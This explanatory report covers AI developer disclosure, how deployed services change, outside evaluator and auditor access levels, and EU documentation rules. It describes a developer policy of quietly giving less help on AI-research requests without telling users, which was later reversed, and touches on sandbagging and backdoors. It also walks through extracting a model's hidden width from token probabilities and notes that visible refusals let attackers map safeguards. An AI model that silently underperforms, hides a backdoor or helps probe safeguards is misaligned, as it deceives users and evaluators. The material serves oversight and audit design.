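# What AI developers should disclose about their models, and to whom

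## What there is to disclose, who might receive it, and how deployed models change

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have information about their systems that outsiders cannot easily obtain, such as which data went into a model, which dangerous tasks it can perform, how often its safety filters fail, and how staff use it before release. Disclosure means providing this information in a document or an answer, while access means being able to query, inspect or test the system itself. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much disclosure and access developers owe, and to whom. Developers can also change an AI service from their own servers at any time without changing the product's name, so an accurate description may not stay accurate for long.

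Public disclosure is patchy and, by one annual measure, getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from data sources to whistleblower policies. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can serve many products.) The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many indicators and added new companies between the two editions. But some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, gave the computing power behind its model in 2024 but left it out a year later. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and what people do with the models after release.

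### The layers of an AI service

A chatbot has several components, one of which is the model. The model's weights, which are numbers learned during training, determine its behaviour. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that might come next, and the surrounding software picks one. The architecture is the arrangement of those calculations. The developer used training data, code, training settings and computing power to produce the weights.

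Developers add other layers on top of the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Tools let the model search the web, run programs or act in other software. Safeguards block harmful use, partly through training the model to refuse and partly through classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen inputs and outputs. The running service produces usage records, and the company also has test results and procedures for deciding on releases and handling incidents.

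These upper layers can matter as much as the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched one model as two products. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders with some of those safeguards lifted. Someone who knew only the weights could not have told which product a customer had. In the company's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though the testers did not try to evade them.

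*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) weighs what outside evaluators gain from four kinds of information (training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards) against the damage a leak could do. The same comparison applies to the whole AI stack.

| Layer | What an outsider can learn from it | What harm exposure could do |
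|---|---|---|
| Weights | With enough testing, nearly everything the model can do, including abilities that refusals normally hide | Theft of the model: a holder can run it, strip out its refusals and pass on copies |
| Architecture and training settings | The model's size and design, and any earlier model it derives from | Rivals copy design choices |
| Code | How the developer trains and runs the model, and whether others could repeat the work | Rivals save engineering effort; intruders look for security flaws |
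| Training data | Which subjects the model may have mastered, whose work it learned from, and whether test questions were among the data | Rivals copy the selection methods; personal or hazardous material spreads |
| Computing power used | The scale of the effort and, roughly, the likely level of ability | Rivals infer budgets and strategy |
| System prompt | The standing instructions, and whether a refusal comes from them or from a lack of ability | Users word requests to get around the instructions |
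| Safeguards | Which misuse the developer tries to block, and how well the blocking works | Attackers learn thresholds and blind spots |
| Tools | Which actions the system can take, and on what data | Attackers learn which connections to target; rivals copy the set-up |
| Usage records | Who uses the system, for what, and how often misuse occurs | Users and client companies lose privacy |
| Test results | Measured abilities and failure rates, and the conditions of each test | Full transcripts may contain dangerous instructions or working bypasses |
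| Company procedures | Who can stop a release, and how staff handle incidents | Details of security arrangements help intruders |

The harm in the right-hand column depends heavily on how much detail a developer discloses. A rival learns little from a list of the topics left out of the training data, but a good deal more from the procedure for filtering that data. Sharing one layer may also reveal part of another. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind each output token may be able to work out parts of the architecture.

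Some layers are also becoming less useful as evidence, most clearly computing power. According to the research group Epoch AI, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) took 90 to 99% of all training computation, and more of it reliably meant a more capable model. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training in reasoning, from data that other models generate, and from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A computation total that leaves out this work can understate how capable a model is.

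### Who might receive it

Regulators have to decide whether a developer has followed the rules, and whether a risk is serious enough to justify demanding a fix or restricting a product. State evaluation institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, are teams of technical testers. They have to judge what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology and whether its safeguards hold, and their findings inform other parts of government. Private auditors decide whether a developer's claims are accurate enough to vouch for.

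Companies that build products on a model decide whether it suits their purpose, and later whether an update requires them to test their product again. Independent researchers need to know whether they can trust and repeat a measurement, and which problems nobody has examined. Members of the public decide whether to use a system, what to tell it, and what to ask of their politicians.

These decisions call for different layers. A hospital that runs an appointment service on another organization's model has little use for the weights but badly needs notice when the model changes. An institute testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon may need access with the safeguards switched off, which no developer could sensibly offer to everyone.

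### Reasons for and against disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives accountability, competition and public trust as the main reasons for greater transparency, under the motto "trust but verify". Buyers can compare products only if they know something about them, and sceptics have little reason to believe a safety claim that nobody can check. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that regulators therefore need to see how models are developed. Outsiders also bring other methods and may catch what a company's own testers missed. Waiting for the market to supply the information looks unpromising, because Wan and colleagues do not expect it to do so for many of the topics on which they found the least information.

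The case against disclosure rests on the harms in the table and the staff time needed to answer outsiders. Attacks on safeguards are the hardest of these harms to dismiss, because a leak that enables them harms the public. Copying mostly costs the developer money, although a copied model can also reach the market without the original's safeguards.

A dispute in June 2026 tested the argument about safeguards in practice. Anthropic had written in Fable 5's system card, the public document issued with a model, that the model would be less helpful on certain requests about building advanced language models, without notifying the user. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, recorded the outcry and the company's reversal within two days of the launch. The company explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so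 they have to be robust", and that robustness takes time. This argument has some merit, because attackers can use each visible block to help work out where the boundary is. But a researcher who got a poor answer from the hidden version could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or the company had suppressed it, and any outside measurement in that area would have been unreliable. The system card had disclosed the policy in general terms, but users were not told when it applied to them.

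### How a deployed system changes

People outside the company tend to assume that a named model does not change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups that rely on this assumption. Software developers want their applications to keep working, researchers want to repeat their experiments, and regulators check a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving it. An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which other software sends requests to a model.

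A provider can break the assumption by putting new weights under the old name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), more reinforcement learning (training by reward), distillation, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. Quantization changes the numbers that produce the answers, even though the developer may consider it routine maintenance.

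The other common changes leave the main model's weights alone.

Anthropic revises the system prompt for its website and apps from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to its API (Anthropic, *System prompts*). The same model can therefore behave differently on the website or apps than through the API. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders track the changes. Willison (2026) turned the published prompts into a dated history and could list what had changed between two Claude releases, including an added browsing tool. For current models, though, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

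**Altered filters.** Within six weeks, Anthropic made Fable 5's filters block more requests in one area and fewer in another. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, announced a new classifier that blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's own testing. That figure counts only blocks, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new filter misses. Retraining a classifier changes its own weights but not the main model's.

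**New tools.** In August 2026 Anthropic extended Claude's memory feature to a second product, with memory on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans, according to its *Release notes* (2026). In November Anthropic began letting some business customers add Claude to video calls as a note-taking participant. Additions like these change what information the system holds and where it can act. Better scaffolding, the software that feeds a model its prompts and manages its repeated steps, can also raise performance markedly without any change to the model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

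**Different inference settings.** Inference is the running of a trained model, and its settings include how much the model reasons before it answers. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level in its programming tool, Claude Code, from high to medium. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that this change left the model's weights untouched. Users could raise the level by hand, but Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not do so in the desktop app.

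**Routing between models.** A service can pass a request to a different model from the one it names. This changes which model produces the answer without altering either model's weights. Fable 5 openly reroutes requests that a classifier flags. At launch, these went to Claude Opus 4.8; by August, those about biology went to its successor, Opus 5. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers might also switch to lighter models at busy times without telling anyone.

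Several changes may also arrive together. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it also introduced new safeguards for business customers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. A customer who noticed different behaviour that week would have had trouble tracing the cause. A product name is therefore too imprecise for testing, where a model version has to mean one fixed combination of weights, system prompt, safeguards and settings that somebody can test again later.

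An invented chatbot, Juniper, shows how quickly a report can go out of date. On Monday, its developer publishes an accurate report. Juniper cannot browse the web, and a single model answers every question. Its system prompt, which the report prints in full, tells it to refer medical questions to a doctor. Its filter stopped 196 of 200 test requests for help with dangerous chemistry.

On Tuesday the company adds web search. On Wednesday an employee shortens the system prompt and drops the line about doctors. On Thursday the company retrains the filter because students have been complaining that it blocks their homework, but nobody repeats the chemistry test. A repeat would have shown 182 requests stopped and 18 getting through, up from 4. On Friday traffic is heavy, so the company sends a third of all questions to a smaller, cheaper model that the report does not mention.

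All four of Monday's statements are now wrong, even though an auditor who compared the main model's weights on Monday and Friday would find them identical. Some of the week's changes may well be improvements, as the students would say. To keep the report accurate, the company would need an update trigger, a rule for which kinds or sizes of change require it to revise a disclosure or repeat a test. Adding a line about web search takes a minute, and rerunning 200 requests takes perhaps an afternoon. But a full outside evaluation can take weeks, and a company that changes its product four times in a week cannot commission one each time.

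A report on a model can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Anderljung and colleagues observed that the assessed risk of a deployed model may change because somebody discovers an ability the first tests missed, or finds a new technique for getting more out of the model. Even if Juniper's developer had changed nothing all week, a clever prompt published on Thursday could have made Monday's figure of 196 too high.

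## Outside evaluators and auditors: proposed levels of access

An outsider could have sent the same 200 requests again on Friday and found that Juniper's chemistry filter now blocked 182 of them, down from 196. But someone who can only send Juniper messages could not tell what the model would reveal if someone trained it not to refuse, or whether it failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it recognised the test and held back. To find out, a tester needs something from inside the company.

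### What each depth of access allows

Testers usually classify access by its depth. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. Charnock and colleagues sort specific methods into these categories, and their black-box category is broad. It includes switching off the filters and questioning both checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and a "helpful-only" variant, which was never trained to refuse.

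In a black-box test of Juniper, the tester might send the 200 chemistry requests to the public service, then to the same model with the filter off, and then to the helpful-only copy. If the public service refuses but the helpful-only copy gives instructions that a chemist judges workable, the model has a dangerous ability that only the safeguards keep users from reaching. If the helpful-only copy produces nonsense, the model probably has little dangerous ability in this area. An ordinary customer could carry out only the first stage, and might reach the request limit before getting enough results to draw a conclusion.

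Black-box testers sometimes also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can help them tell a refusal from a real failure. In December 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence.

Black-box access reveals the least about how the developer built the model. Most of the danger comes from the special versions, since a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only copy to plan a cyberattack. A leaked list of successful bypasses would also help other attackers.

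Grey-box access adds token probabilities and fine-tuning, among other things. Suppose Juniper names the right chemical once in a thousand tries when someone asks which one completes a dangerous recipe. A tester who asks 200 times has only about an 18% chance of seeing the right answer even once. A tester who can read the probabilities can find the 0.001 probability without waiting for the answer to appear. In a fine-tuning test, the tester trains Juniper further on a few hundred chemistry answers and then repeats the original requests. This can reveal abilities that the refusals were hiding, and so gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do. This test is especially relevant where customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

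Leaked records of these tests could give attackers the fine-tuning data and bypass methods. Token probabilities reveal architectural details because of how language models compute them.

At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers. This *d* is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and gives a rough guide to its size. A final table of weights, *W*, has one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the table by the list *h* gives every token a score, called a logit:

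*z* = *Wh*

The software then converts the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while the width is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its hidden list is (*a*, *b*), and its table turns that list into the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Whatever the question, the third score is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is their difference. An outsider who has never seen the table can collect the scores from a few dozen varied questions, find that two numbers always determine all four, and conclude that the width must be 2.

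With a real model, the outsider collects the scores from more than *d* questions and arranges them in a matrix with one column per question. The matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in it, cannot exceed *d*. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, measures the size of each direction. The sizes drop almost to zero after the *d*-th, so the outsider can find *d* by counting the sizes before the drop. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as raw scores. A token's log-probability equals its score minus a constant shared by every token in that answer, and subtracting one token's value from all the others removes the constant.

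In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on commercial models. The public interface showed only a few probabilities per answer, so they used a feature that boosts chosen tokens to reveal the other probabilities. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the final table of each of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The attack exposed only one of many layers, so a rival would learn something about the model's size but little about what made it good.

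White-box access also lets testers see the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and its gradients (how much a small change in an input or weight would alter the result). Testers can also fine-tune the model with their own loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

Suppose poisoned training data has taught Juniper to drop its refusals whenever a message contains a certain five-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases, so a tester has almost no hope of finding this backdoor by guessing. A white-box tester can alter the activations directly and look for a change that produces the forbidden behaviour. This may expose the behaviour without revealing the phrase that triggers it. Testers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to look for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming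 on a test).

White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the model and, in the extreme case, its weights. So far, its benefits have been seen mostly in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

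### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. Testers can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which tricks they happen to try. Black-box methods also have a poor record of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can scrutinise a system far more closely with white-box access to its inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to the company's documents, code, data and internal findings.

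*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) concluded that auditors should get black-box access at minimum. Black-box access protects trade secrets and personal data better than deeper access does, and it makes audits easier to standardise. A test that needs only questions and answers still works when a developer replaces the architecture, whereas a tool built to read one model's activations may have to be rebuilt for the next model.

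These conclusions are compatible, since a necessary minimum may still be insufficient. Cen and Alur also offer a method for deciding when auditors need more access. They treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the claim being tested determines what evidence the auditor needs. The papers still disagree about the starting point. Cen and Alur begin with black-box access and add to it as the question requires, while Casper and colleagues regard an audit without deeper access as weak from the outset.

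The better approach depends on what the auditor is looking for. If a bank says its lending model treats men and women alike, an auditor can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the outputs may well show whether the claim is true. But an auditor looking for a rare and catastrophic behaviour that nobody has yet described has no specific claim to test.

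For dangerous abilities, Casper and colleagues have the stronger case. One workable recipe proves that a danger exists, but 200 failed attempts to get one prove little. Even if those 200 requests were a random sample of what users send, the model could still produce a workable recipe in up to about 1.5% of responses, at 95% confidence, and attackers' requests are not a random sample. The argument about changing architectures is a good one against some tools for interpreting activations, but it is weaker against fine-tuning, which works on neural networks of many designs.

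### Three dimensions and three levels

Developers and evaluators need to agree on how deeply evaluators can access the model, what information they receive about it, and how long they have to test it. Charnock and colleagues treat these as three separate dimensions. They divide information into four types and grade each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. In the table below, dual-use material has both harmless and harmful uses, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

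| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Share of dual-use data; estimates of how much passed the filters; its prevalence by language and medium | Detailed composition; methods of collecting, filtering and generating data; controlled searches of the datasets |
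| Deployment settings | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data connections; inference settings | Design of the scaffolding, including its filters on outside sources |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones, and about how testers drew out abilities | Methods, frequency, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports, red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well safeguards work |
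| Safeguards | List of safeguards, types of incident tracked and known weaknesses | Thresholds, error rates and design of the filters | Direct access to the filters; data used to train refusals; rules on staff access |

More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. A tester with the full training data may still miss a backdoor that would be visible in the activations, and a tester with a thousand pages of documents and four days will not read most of them. Token probabilities can save some time, because they give a steadier estimate from fewer questions.

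Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels and match these to the wording of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the methods. It recognises three standards of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

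**AL1**, which the paper matches to "best practice", gives evaluators black-box access, including to helpful-only versions, checkpoints and chains of thought, and lets them turn filters off. The accompanying information is mostly minimal, and testing lasts at least 20 business days. The paper suggests this level for a minor update, or for a new model that poses little systemic risk.

**AL2** corresponds to "the state of the art". Testers can fine-tune the model on any data, change how it samples tokens, and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses. They also learn more about the deployment settings and the company's test methods. This level might suit a model with a significant jump in abilities.

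**AL3**, for "more innovative" arrangements, gives evaluators full access to activations, gradients and filters, along with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues reserve it for cases such as a model with a sharp jump in abilities whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

The match with the code is their own reading, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. The labels are also imprecise. AL1 is labeled as providing minimal information, but it includes the design and error rates of the safeguards, which count as substantial in the table above. It includes them because evaluators under the code have to judge whether the safeguards work. AL2 is labeled as providing substantial information but adds nothing on training data, because no leading developer appeared to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. A company could therefore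 advertise "AL2 access" while telling its testers very little about the model's training data.

Testing time in practice fell well short of even the lowest level. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, early access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues give the testing time as "less than a week" in one passage and one week in another. The code treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but they usually have no time to build new tests or rerun those that failed. Calling AL1 "best practice" therefore overstates what the industry does.

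A longer test gives better evidence about the tested version, but the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, and the released version may then differ too much for that evidence to apply. The developer could freeze the model for a month, which would set back its release schedule somewhat, or testers could repeat a short set of tests on the final version. The repeated tests would catch some changes, but not those in areas they don't cover.

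### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing developers as whole organisations, because even a perfect test of one model would reveal little about its developer. Thieves might steal the weights because of poor security, or staff might use a more dangerous model that the company has never released. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, applicable rules and good industry practice.

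They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level might become feasible.

| Level and duration | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; logits; limited documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Already |
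| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; decision records; samples of logs and data; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
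| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; inspection of weights; several independent teams; unannounced visits | Determined attempts to deceive the auditors | Few errors with any real likelihood | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. A typical finding would be that a three-week test produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor still takes some things on trust, which would not satisfy a reader who believed that the company would exploit any opening to deceive its auditors.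 AAL-4 is meant for such readers, and Brundage and colleagues mention agreements between the United States and China as a possible use.

These audits also deal with updates more directly than a single pre-release test can. At AAL-2, auditors compare a statistical signature of the model they are examining with that of the model customers use, which should expose some substitutions. At AAL-3, automatic monitoring checks for changes in behaviour, and a material change downgrades the certificate. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. In Juniper's case, the finding on chemistry requests would have lapsed on Thursday, when the company retrained the filter.

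An AL describes the access a developer gives the people testing a model, while an AAL describes how far somebody else may rely on an auditor's conclusion, often about the company as a whole. The two tend to rise together, since confidence usually requires access, but a high level of one doesn't guarantee a high level of the other. Suppose Juniper's developer grants a team AL3 access for six weeks, and the team finds nothing alarming. Its work would give limited assurance about the company, because the team could know this one model extremely well and still be unable to say whether the company has a stronger model in its laboratory, whether managers ignored an earlier warning, or whether the company will serve the same version next month.

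The level numbers do not match across the proposals either. An AAL-1 auditor may see logits, which Brundage and colleagues list under black-box access. Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box access and withhold them until AL3, though they allow log-probabilities at AL2. A contract that promises only "black-box access" or "level 1" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it would be better to list each method of access.

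Independence matters more for an audit than for a technical test because readers of an audit rely on the auditor's judgement. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test AI or might supply such audits, including Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit evaluator, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But the paper also proposes constraints on that market, such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, somebody other than the company under audit would have to pay for the audit.

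### What government testers receive

Public institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, under voluntary agreements. Apart from the model itself, some of the most sensitive material they receive concerns safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of the design, known weaknesses, content policies and the scores the classifiers assign. The scores are particularly useful because a customer whose request is blocked learns only that it failed, while a tester who sees the score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after a change of wording knows the request is closer to getting through.

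This is deeper access than most outside researchers get, but it is uneven. The British institute could have detailed information about a company's filters but get no more than a week with a new model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this assurance, although OpenAI would at least be on record if it proved false.

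The American institute has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The article criticises the institute for concentrating on national security, leaving out matters such as privacy, and for calling itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The institute has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), raised a different concern about its independence: officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although it is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

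Under a voluntary agreement, a company may show more to testers it trusts, and the two sides can change the terms as the technology changes. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A developer that expects an awkward result can offer testers three days instead of 20, and the public may never learn that they asked for more. Publishing the access terms with the findings would expose this at little risk to security, because readers need to know how long the testers had and which versions they saw, but don't need to know how they got past the filter.

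### Giving access without handing over the weights

A developer can give testers deep access without sending them a copy of the model. Under structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and testers use a controlled interface. A tester might request the activations in one layer while Juniper answers a certain question, and the server would run the model and return only those activations. The developer can limit the number of requests, log each one and close the account on an agreed date. These measures reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it. The attack on token probabilities shows that someone can work out a secret by combining enough answers that look harmless. Tight limits on requests also restrict honest testers.

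Some material is better examined at the company's offices than copied to outside computers. The company can provide a document review room, vet visitors beforehand and stop them from connecting their own devices to a network. It can also divide the work, so that the person who examines the training data never sees the safety filters. Banks, drug makers and other regulated businesses are already familiar with such arrangements. On-site review suits decision records and security plans particularly well. It is less convenient for tests that need weeks of computing, and the company's staff have to spend time supervising the visit.

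A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data and programs hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, the evaluator loads the test questions in the same way, and only the agreed results come out. Keeping the questions secret is important because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The enclave can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights file. If the developer later serves a file with a different fingerprint, the evaluator will know that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters, since even harmless quantization would alter the fingerprint.

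Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a statement about its data or computations without revealing them. It could in principle show that a dataset contained none of the documents on a forbidden list, though not whether the list itself was sensible.

There is little evidence that any of this works at full scale. Charnock and colleagues report that privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Brundage and colleagues refer to early pilots at AAL-1, but that level needs only an interface and some confidential information, so such pilots cannot show whether an enclave could support weeks of white-box work on a leading model. Even so, Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" with existing technical and legal protections. That seems plausible,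 since AL2 mainly involves fine-tuning and token probabilities, which some developers have offered through interfaces.

### California's proposal for evaluators inside developers

All these techniques depend on a developer agreeing to admit outsiders. A California bill, AB 1, would remove that choice for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development of the most advanced AI. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, and it provides for "state-assigned embedded evaluators" to oversee these developers. The developers would also have to assess their most advanced models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

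The arrangement resembles AAL-3 in that an evaluator who stays with a company can follow decisions as they are made and notice unannounced changes. Because the state would assign evaluators, a developer also could not choose the one most likely to approve of it. But a permanent presence does not guarantee deep access. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify which models, records and meetings the evaluators could see, and a permanent evaluator with only black-box access to the models could miss the same backdoor as an outsider. Over time, evaluators may also become reluctant to embarrass the people they work beside, a familiar problem for regulators in other industries. Rotating them would help, but the evaluation would lose some of their knowledge of the company.

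The bill builds on existing California measures. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry law also sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity. In November, the state government recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

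In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems, and described it as adding embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement" to the state's existing transparency law. A bipartisan draft in Congress may be an obstacle to the bill. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it when California's legislators began work on AB 1.

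## The EU's rules on model documentation

While California's AB 1 would place evaluators inside the largest developers, the European Union's AI Act relies more on documents that developers have to write and keep up to date. These duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

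The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took ten times that amount. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. The provider can try to rebut that presumption. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

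### Who receives which document

Article 53 of the Act sets out different documents for different readers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation on a model's architecture, training, data, computing power and energy use. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. National authorities can also obtain the documentation, but only through the AI Office.

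Downstream companies, which build the model into their own products, receive a different document without having to ask. Annex XII lists the document's minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. The only document that Article 53 requires providers to publish is a summary of the training content.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires authorities to treat what they receive as confidential. It also exempts providers of open-source models from both sets of documentation if they publish the weights and information on the architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption is based on the assumption that anyone can inspect an open model. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because weights reveal little about which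 data went into training or whether the developer respected copyright.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that even adherence to the code "does not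 constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

### The Model Documentation Form

The code's *Model Documentation Form* turns the two annexes into a list of fields, many with a recommended length, such as 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. Boxes beside each field show which of three audiences may receive the answer.

| Field | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request through the AI Office | Downstream companies, automatically |
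|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integrating the model | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
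| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
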